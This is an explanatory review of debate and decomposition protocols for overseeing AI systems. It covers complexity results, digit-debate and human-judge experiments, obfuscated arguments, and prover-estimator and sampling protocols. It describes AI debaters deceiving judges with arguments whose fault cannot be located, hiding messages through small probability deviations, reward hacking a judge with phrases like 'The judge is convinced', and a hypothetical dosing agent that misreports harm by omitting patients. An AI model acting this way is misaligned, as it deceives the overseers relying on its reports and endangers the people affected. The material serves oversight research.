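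The halving game shows why memory is the limit. At each midpoint, the defender has to write down the complete state of the calculation, which must be short enough for the judge to read. The number of steps matters much less. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2^*n* possible states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself. Halving reduces 2^*n* steps to one step in *n* rounds. With 100 bits of memory, 100 rounds would be enough to narrow a calculation too long for any computer on Earth to finish down to a single step.

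Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues present the comparison only as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Human judges don't follow a fixed program, and some questions, such as whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, have no agreed formula. Still, the result gives a reason to think that a judge's limited time need not restrict what two strong debaters can establish.

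Random events in a simulation also cause difficulties, because a dishonest defender can choose them so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. A judge who checks one step would find nothing wrong. Another problem is that the original argument lets the honest debater do an exponential amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that address both problems.

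### Debates about hidden pictures

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, using images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those few pixels. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the share of images on which the judge chose the correct digit.

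| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the third is more comparable to random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. When the liar commits to a digit, the judge compares only two, and the honest program can pick pixels that rule out that lie. To compensate, the researchers played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a success for the liar if any of them won. Even in the stricter comparison, using the third column, debate improved accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

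The gap between the last two columns shows the effect of not letting a debater change its claim. With four pixels, this commitment added more than 25 points.

Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest program couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A debater that can only show what is present has trouble proving that something is absent, which matters in the dosing case because it depends on 60 absent patients.

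The programs in this experiment chose their pixels by searching through thousands of continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. They used no language and were not trained as debaters, so the experiment tested the structure of the game under nearly ideal play.

The researchers also played an informal version among themselves with photographs of cats and dogs. The human judge could not see the photo, and each debater could reveal one pixel. An honest player might say that one spot was the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, might call it a blade of grass, and the honest player would reply that grass would continue above and below the spot. They argued until they disagreed about the colour of a single pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play, but they did not test this formally.

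### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript, and human time is limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest total number of bits the judge must look up, in the question's data and the transcript, for the honest side to be able to guarantee a correct verdict.

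The main theorem is that debate can settle a question about *n* bits of data with a number of lookups proportional to log *n* exactly when the question belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer also use a fixed text of polynomial length, prepared in advance for each input size. In this idealised setting, any question that debate can settle efficiently needs very few lookups.

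The proof relies on cross-examination. After an ordinary debate, the defender writes out every step of the calculation the judge would otherwise perform to reach a verdict. The challenger either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step the challenger has named, then looks up the two inputs and the output of that step. Naming one step out of *m* takes log₂ *m* bits, so the judge needs at most

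log₂ *m* + 3

lookups. A calculation with a million simple steps requires about 23. For 1,024 simple steps the figure is 13, and the judge can skip the ten rounds of halving, though the defender has to write out all 1,024 results.

When every bit of the data can affect the answer, a judge needs at least about 20 lookups to decide a question about a million bits. Each lookup returns a 0 or a 1, so it can at most double the number of places the judge might look next. With 20 lookups, about a million places can influence the verdict.

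Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of lookups at "around 20" for a million bits of data, regardless of how difficult the question is. That is somewhat optimistic, because the theorem leaves room for a constant factor. If the judge's own calculation took a trillion steps, the formula would allow up to 43 lookups, which is still a tiny share of the transcript.

The theorem counts lookups but does not measure how hard each one is for a person. For example, a doctor may need half an hour to understand one patient's record. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows. The paper leaves open whether debates between actual language models follow the same pattern.

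An earlier use of cross-examination was to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI in 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert. One obstacle was that a debater could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning only after hearing the objection. The agent in the dosing case could do this by saying that it had removed "incomplete" records, which might mean records with missing data or records of patients who had stopped treatment. If the challenger can make the agent define the word early on, the agent can't switch to the other meaning later.

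### Answering every branch

Unlike debate, decomposition doesn't require an opponent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a difficult question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and uses the results to answer the original question. The model then learns to produce that final answer directly. In the next round, the copies are better, so the person can answer harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too.

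At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, without its help. Once the model has learned those, the person can answer questions that split into easy ones. Each round adds a level to the tree of questions, but nobody works through all of it, because the model has already learned to answer the questions at the lower levels. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

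Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the model working on the cost would ask about construction, maintenance and disruption, and could get help with each. Somebody then has to decide how much money reliability is worth. The method has no outside measure of a good answer, so the model learns such value judgments from how the person combines the answers.

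The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The decomposition resembles the halving game, because applying the rule 40 times is the same as applying it 20 times and then 20 times again. On all five tasks, iterated amplification reached good results almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the source of the decompositions per task.

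The decompositions came from a short program, since every task had a known way to split it. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from decompositions. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) applies the same idea to judging work that an AI system has already done. It builds on reward modelling, the part of RLHF in which a model learns to imitate people's ratings. In recursive reward modelling, systems trained on simpler tasks help the person rate the output of a more capable system. If that system writes a novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. If it writes a research paper, they might check that it ran the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately. Each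 helper has a narrower task than the system it helps to judge, and the person can train the helper with ratings in the same way.

The list of checks has to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the person overlooks some aspect of the result, the new system may change that aspect in any direction. In the dosing case, one helper could approve the code, another the arithmetic and a third the layout of the tables. But if no helper compares the patients in the tables with those in the records, the agent loses no reward for excluding the 60. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose a list of checks and another could look for gaps in it. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one level to the next or training could correct them.

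### People who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can reach a correct verdict by each judging a small piece of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Other participants each saw one step and judged it, for example by estimating how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree of subclaims passed.

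They analysed 49 trees and collected 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claim were guessing. With the most favourable settings for each condition, accuracy was 55% for the claim alone, 65% with quotations and 69% with both subclaims and quotations. In the last condition, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 true ones.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their estimates and where they set the threshold for passing. The researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results, and other settings reduced the accuracy of the deepest trees to 59% or 55%. Ought notes that the results do not show whether the deeper trees were really better than the shallower ones.

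In one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases participants had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

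The digit experiment had a similar weakness, and both cases suggest that opponents should be able to say in their own words that something is missing. For the doctor, "the records contain 4,000 patients and the tables contain 3,940" would be enough to start with. Ought recommended allowing rebuttals of this kind but had not yet tried them.

The procedure also rejected 12 true claims under the same setting. In half of these cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without ever saying so directly, and a few short quotations from the review would not convey that opinion.

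An earlier experiment, described in *solving math problems by relay*, shows how much depends on how people divide the work. In late 2018, participants each spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed their notes to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read the notes, but making good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organiser drew no firm conclusion, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have affected the outcome.

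### One path or every branch

Suppose a question splits in two at each of ten levels. Decomposing it in full means checking 1,024 leaf claims and combining answers 1,023 times. In a debate, the challenger picks one branch at each level, and the judge checks only the leaf claim at the end. With twenty levels, full decomposition involves more than a million leaf claims, while the judge in a debate still checks one.

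Iterated amplification avoids most of this work because the trained model answers the subquestions. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the model. But the person has to rely on what the model learned earlier. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below.

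Debate also has an advantage when there are many possibilities. Decomposition needs 1,023 pairwise comparisons to find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations. In a debate, one system names a destination and the other names a better one if it can, so the judge may need only one comparison. Irving and colleagues argue more broadly that debate can work even when no person could come up with the right subquestions. In the dosing decision, for example, debate rewards the challenger for finding out who is missing from the tables, a question the doctor would have to think of herself if she decomposed the decision.

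The comparison is closer on errors. A judge who gets 1% of leaf claims wrong would make about ten mistakes over 1,024 leaves, and if the final answer depends on every leaf, that answer will almost certainly be wrong. A debate that came down to one randomly chosen leaf would go wrong only 1% of the time, but debaters don't choose at random. The defender in the halving game can't remove the fault, but it can put it in a step that the judge tends to misjudge. If debaters learn which claims those are, the judge could be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

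Decomposition gives the model less reason to do this. Each copy answers its own subquestion and, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, is trained only to solve the problem in front of it. It has no final answer to defend. But because all the copies come from the same model, they can share a blind spot, and the procedure doesn't reward anyone for exposing it.

Debate suits a question that one false claim can decide, such as whether the agent counted everyone the drug harmed. Decomposition is better suited to a question that requires the doctor to weigh several considerations together, such as whether the new rule is worth adopting at a 2.5% rate of serious harm. That depends on the benefit to the other patients, the alternatives and how much risk the hospital accepts.

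In complexity theory, recursion through a tree of polynomial depth solves exactly the same problems as debate, those in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues propose ways to combine the two methods, such as training the subquestion-writing system to expose inconsistencies in the answers. More simply, the hospital could divide the decision into parts and hold a debate only on the parts where two systems disagree.

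## When nobody can find the faulty step

The halving game works because the challenger can redo the calculation and see, at every midpoint, which half contains the error. A challenger that knows the final result is wrong but can't redo the calculation has to guess which half. It needs ten correct guesses to narrow 1,024 steps down to the faulty one, which happens about 0.1% of the time. In nearly all the remaining debates, the judge ends up at a correct step and rules for the wrong side.

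In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people can deliberately create this situation in ordinary language. They had no fix for these obfuscated arguments, and much of the later theory of debate is an attempt to find one.

### What the physics debates showed

The report describes a continuation of the human debates that had led to cross-examination. Debaters argued for different answers to physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers accepted only judges who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

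Many early debates failed for simpler reasons, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with them. Dishonest debaters steered away from their weak points, so the new rules made each side state separate claims and argue about one at a time. Dishonest debaters could also raise the same question repeatedly, so a debater now lost a few points each time it chose where the debate went next. Debaters could also gain from overconfidence. If the honest side gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest side gives it 99.99%, the dishonest side looks better 98% of the time. The researchers scored debaters on how much probability they gave to the right answer, so that the overconfident side lost more on the rare false claims than it gained on the true ones.

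None of these changes prevented obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, neither half looked more suspicious, and there seemed to be no easy way to find the fault without reading every claim.

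Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could make them fail. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the ends of its branches, the two sides disagreed only slightly, at most about 100% against 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

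The report gives examples but no success rate, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults. Physics problems may also suit this tactic unusually well. But the debaters were people with limited time, and an AI system trained to win could search for such arguments far more thoroughly.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false

An honest debater can be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, because it reached its own answer by a different route. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, is not prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. If it could reliably tell which, it could use that ability to factor the number, and nobody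 knows a fast way to do that.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is easier to verify than a search for factors. The physics problems are harder. An expert may know from experience that one way of setting up a problem leads to a clean answer and another to a mess, but be unable to justify that instinct to a layperson. When the dishonest debater picks the messy set-up, the expert can't tell from that experience where it goes wrong.

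The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which step is faulty either. To defend a false claim F in pure logic, it can pick a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then assert both A and "if A is true, then F is true." Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A challenger that knows F is false but knows nothing about A can only guess which assertion is false, with a 50% chance of being right.

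The debater can then support both assertions similarly, with new statements that are about 50% likely. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false. For a physics problem, the debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions that it can use to support almost anything.

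### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. If nobody knows which one, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it requires 500 checks.

Passing the ten checks is almost no evidence that the argument is sound, because a sound argument always passes and the faulty one also passes 99% of the time. A judge who initially thought the argument had a 50% chance of being faulty would still put that chance at 49.7% after it passed.

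Random checks work much better when an argument's conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to be false, ten checks will find a false step about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its faults, either because the argument is small enough or because its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

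The theoretical case for debate is weaker when nobody can find the faulty step. The proof that debates can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the fault. According to Barnes and Christiano, the problems that debaters with realistic limits can settle fall in a class called MA, in which a judge who may toss coins checks a written proof. MA is close to NP, whose problems a judge could already settle by checking a proof from one AI system, with no opponent.

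Decomposition has the same weakness. If a model splits a question into subquestions it can't answer, the errors pass up to the final answer, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

### A dosing rule that rests on a thousand choices

In a different version of the dosing case, the agent's analysis rests on 1,000 small choices about the records, such as which of two blood pressure readings to use and whether two entries describe the same hospital stay. No single line of code excludes the 60 patients. The challenger has learned from other hospitals' data that a 1.0% rate of serious harm is too low for patients like these. It is right, but it can't show the doctor why, and the agent can reply that this hospital is different.

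If a single choice caused the whole error, ten random checks would give the doctor a 1% chance of finding it. Now suppose 60 of the choices each leave one harmed patient out of the count. Ten checks would find at least one of these omissions about 46% of the time. But correcting one omission would raise the rate only from 1.02% to 1.04%, so the agent could admit the mistake and keep its recommendation.

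The doctor would do better to treat the checks as a sample. Checking 100 choices should reveal about six lost patients, which suggests about 60 among all 1,000. Spreading the error out makes it easier to detect, provided the doctor can recognise each small fault and estimates the total from the sample.

This stops working if every choice is defensible on its own but most of them lean towards a lower rate. The doctor could check all 1,000 and find no false claim. Barnes and Christiano's rules allow a debater to argue about whether a set of claims, taken together, supports the answer. But the challenger would still have to convince the doctor that the choices lean one way, which may be as hard as showing the original error.

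### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to have an AI challenger check every step so that the judge doesn't have to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, so called because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater needs only slightly more effort than solving the problem would take, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

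Their main protocol uses the kind of cross-examination that lets a judge read very little of a debate. The defender writes out every step, the challenger works through them all and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Cross-examination generally lets a participant question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. A copy that doesn't know which point is in dispute can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. With a language model, the questioner can remove the earlier messages and ask again. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and Christiano brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the written argument also prevents this kind of adjustment, because the defender has to commit to every step before learning which one the challenger will pick.

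This works for the 1,000 choices in the dosing case. The challenger examines them all and finds the bad one, and the doctor checks only that one. But the challenger has to predict how the doctor would judge each choice, because it gains nothing by pointing out a fault the doctor wouldn't recognise.

#### When people disagree about a step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover steps on which people disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in the study's methods. The system states that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks human raters. The system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

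The number of raters needed doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can be very large. In the proof, it depends on how strongly the final answer reacts to changes in the human answers. If a one-point change in the human answers moves the final probability by at most one point, settling a single disputed step takes about 20 million answers. A practical version would have to accept a much rougher comparison.

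#### Arguments too long to write down

Doubly-efficient debate can't handle arguments that are too long to write out. Forty rounds of splitting each claim in two produce about a trillion leaf claims, and the defender must write down every one for the challenger to check. The original debate protocol could in principle handle such a tree by following one path through it. For a large software change, doubly-efficient debate would require the defender to document how and why every part of the code works.

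An AI system may also have learned things that it can't turn into a written argument of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any protocol could handle such cases and still give the honest side an efficient strategy. They listed obfuscated arguments under future work in the slides for their 2024 presentation of the work.

### Putting odds on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again splits claims into parts but no longer asks the challenger to find the fault. One AI system, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one subclaim that has not been split further.

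In a normal debate, the honest challenger loses if it can't say which subclaim is false. Here the challenger only has to put numbers on its uncertainty, and the prover has to find an error in those numbers.

Suppose the prover claims that the dosing analysis is sound and splits this into ten subclaims, one for each source of data, all of which must be true for the analysis to be sound. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator correctly gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. It gives each subclaim a 90% chance, because each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, since one false subclaim makes the main claim false.

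The prover picks the subclaim about laboratory results and says that 90% is too low. The doctor checks it. If it is true, the estimator's figure was off by 0.1 and the prover gains 0.1. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. The prover's average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The table compares this with two other situations in which the estimator gives the same figures.

| Situation | Prover's best move | Average reward |
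|---|---|---|
| One subclaim is false, nobody knows which | None does better than chance | 0 |
| One subclaim is false, the prover knows which | Pick it and say 90% is too high | 0.9 |
| All ten subclaims are true, the prover knows this | Pick any and say 90% is too low | 0.1 |

A prover gains nothing by hiding a fault that it can't find, and if it knows where the fault is, it gains most by exposing it. The estimator can avoid the loss in the second row by working out which subclaim is false, which requires knowing roughly as much as the prover.

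The protocol has two more rewards. The prover gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate, so in this example it would have done better to admit that the analysis was unsound. It can also get a reward when the estimator contradicts itself. If the estimator had given the main claim a 30% chance and then given the subclaims probabilities that implied 0%, the prover could have gained by predicting the drop. Rewards grow each round, so the final comparison with the person's verdict counts most.

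The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least a certain positive reward if it splits the claim in a way that meets a condition called stability. Some estimator can keep the average reward lower for a prover that often lies, using computation comparable to the prover's. The second part holds even when the prover's splits are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

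What "comparable" means depends heavily on the number of subclaims in each split. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is that number. For two subclaims the factor is 64, and for ten, as in the example, it is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that each split has only a few subclaims.

The proof also doesn't give trainers a way to build the estimator. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's figures against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Trainers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. Because the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, the judge could still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.

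### Conclusions that one small error can overturn

The last row of the table shows why the theorem needs stability. The ten subclaims and the conclusion are all true, yet the estimator can give the conclusion a 0% chance and lose only 0.1 when the doctor checks a subclaim. If the prover splits each subclaim into ten more, the estimator can spread its doubt over 100 leaf claims and lose only 0.01. A prover with a true but delicate argument would earn hardly more than one with a false argument.

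Stability limits how much the answer can depend on small errors in the parts. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

A low ρ means a sturdy argument. In the dosing example, ρ is 10 because a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to be false. An argument with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000.

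Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the average chance of error among the supporting studies would have to reach one in four. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 studies split in the same proportion.

The condition excludes mathematical proofs, long calculations and any other argument in which every step is essential, unless the prover can find at least one stable way to support the same conclusion. Without one, the prover can't earn the reward for a correct answer, even if both debaters know the answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They suggest that debaters could use computer-verifiable proofs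 for the mathematical parts of a question and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. A guarantee that depends on such a fine distinction may be hard to apply to debates in ordinary language.

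### Letting the challenger sample

Two of those three researchers then led work on a simpler protocol. In the version that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes, the defender splits its claim into subclaims. The defender loses at once if the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

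Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support its claim. If most papers don't support it, then at least a quarter of the papers the defender counted as supporting the claim don't. Checking one of those counted papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie, however many papers there are. If the defender instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper would overturn the majority. The challenger would have to check all 50, so the rules let the challenger reject the argument as too sensitive.

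With several levels of splitting, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. If each split had 99 parts, checking every leaf claim would take 970,299 judgments. If every part of a split is essential, ρ equals the number of parts, and sampling saves no work over checking them all.

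This protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy could depend in complicated ways on the prover it faced. Li and colleagues therefore expect their version to be easier to train.

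They also prove that when the best available way of splitting a claim has a stability of ρ at each of *d* levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* human judgments to find a false subclaim reliably. The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the protocol can ask people questions but can't assume any connection between one answer and another. Within that model, no set of rules can avoid this requirement for long arguments in which every step is essential. A protocol might do better if the doctor's verdict on one patient's record reliably predicted her verdicts on similar records, but someone would have to show that it does.

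*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need no opponent, in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who can consult people. Li and colleagues describe protocols of this kind that work when errors in a small fraction of the human answers don't change the result, which is a form of stability, or when those answers have a special algebraic structure.

### Honest arguments with a second purpose

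All these protocols aim at correct verdicts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways and may choose among them for its own reasons. The debater decides which true claims to present, in what order and with what emphasis.

Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the defender states how likely each step is. The judge can't demand perfect accuracy, and so doesn't punish small deviations. If the true probability is 75%, the defender might state 75.1% at one step and make similar small increases at the others. The judge learns nothing from a single increase, but a long run of them can carry information about something outside the question, such as which manufacturer the system favours. Holland and colleagues show that the total information can grow in proportion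 to the number of rounds while the defender keeps winning.

A partial remedy is to have the challenger look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This narrows the range of deviations a debater can get away with, but gives the judge more work. The result concerns a mathematical model with one particular kind of hidden message. It doesn't show whether trained language models would hide messages this way, or whether such messages would influence a human judge. Even a complete solution to obfuscated arguments would still let debaters choose which true statements to make.

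### A trial with small language models

The theorems describe what ideal players would do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train real models in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and took questions about long passages from a reading test called QuALITY. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

In each training round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. The prover trained less often, by reinforcement learning, and received rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for splits that led to correct answers. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover's behaviour barely changed. The larger models did no better, although the biggest trained for four days.

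A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave figures close to 50% at every level even though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and that larger models alone would not fix it, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may not steer training towards it. That is possible, but their experiment can't establish it. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts never reaches the situation the theory describes, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden faults, so they did not test obfuscation. The trial does show that trainers can't assume a model will be able to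 split claims or estimate their probability.

### Where the difficulty has gone

In theory, doubly-efficient debate solves the problem for arguments short enough to write out. An AI challenger that can predict human verdicts will find the faulty step, and the judge only has to confirm it.

In the physics debates, a false conclusion could win with a long argument because nobody could find its fault. Under the later protocols it should lose, but so will a true conclusion whose only known support is a long chain of essential steps. Rejecting a true conclusion is usually the safer mistake, because a hospital that wrongly rejects a dosing rule keeps its current practice, while one that wrongly accepts it may harm patients. The harm from such rejections depends on how many correct decisions lack sturdy support, and nobody has measured that. If Barnes and Christiano were right that many important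 decisions lack it, a hospital following these protocols would turn down a lot of good advice.

Some arguments can be rebuilt so that they no longer depend on every step. The agent could repeat its dosing analysis 200 times, making different reasonable choices about the records each time, and claim that 180 of the analyses are sound and support the rule. If fewer than half of the 200 actually were sound and supported the rule, at least 80 of those 180 would be faulty, so a challenger that picked one of the 180 at random would have at least a 44% chance of picking a faulty one. The challenger would then have to show the doctor what was wrong with that analysis, which may still rest on 1,000 choices.

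## Choosing and combining human judges

Every procedure so far ends with a person, such as the doctor, deciding whether a small claim is true. Most of the theorems about these procedures assume her answers are correct. If she misreads a patient's record, the verdict is wrong however well the debaters argued.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some mistakes are random. A tired doctor skips a line or confuses two dates, and another doctor reading the same record probably wouldn't make the same mistake. If each doctor judges a record correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three doctors is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 99.1% of the time.

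Other mistakes are systematic: many people make the same one for the same reason. Suppose the records of 40 of the 60 excluded patients contain the phrase "stopped at own request" and show signs of liver damage only in the laboratory results several pages later. Most doctors take the phrase at face value, so a doctor judges such a record correctly only 10% of the time. A majority of three doctors would be right 2.8% of the time, less often than one doctor alone.

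A debater can seek out errors like this. The agent could admit that the drug harmed the 20 patients with clear records but deny that it harmed the other 40, which gives a rate of 1.5% (60 in 4,000) instead of 2.5%. No matter how the challenger narrows the dispute, it ends at one of those 40 records, and the doctor will probably rule for the agent. The doctors could still score 99% on a test of randomly chosen records, because the 40 make up only 1% of the total.

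The challenger can correct this error by pointing to the laboratory results, but only if it knows that doctors misread the phrase and the doctor accepts the correction.

Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. In one training run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model arguing before an AI judge learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

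### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The most detailed evidence on human judges comes from the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, an extended version of a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false statement that fitted a general misconception about the topic. For instance, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find it plausible that the country only researched them.

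Participants first said which general belief they held, then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a three-round debate and chose again. The researchers balanced each condition so that roughly half the participants began with the false general belief, which let them count how often a debate corrected or misled people. They analysed 507 human decisions.

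| What participants did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three people after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
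| Vote of three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the plain debate and the two kinds of vote showed a statistically significant improvement. Of the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. The consultant moved about as many people toward the true statement as away from it, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

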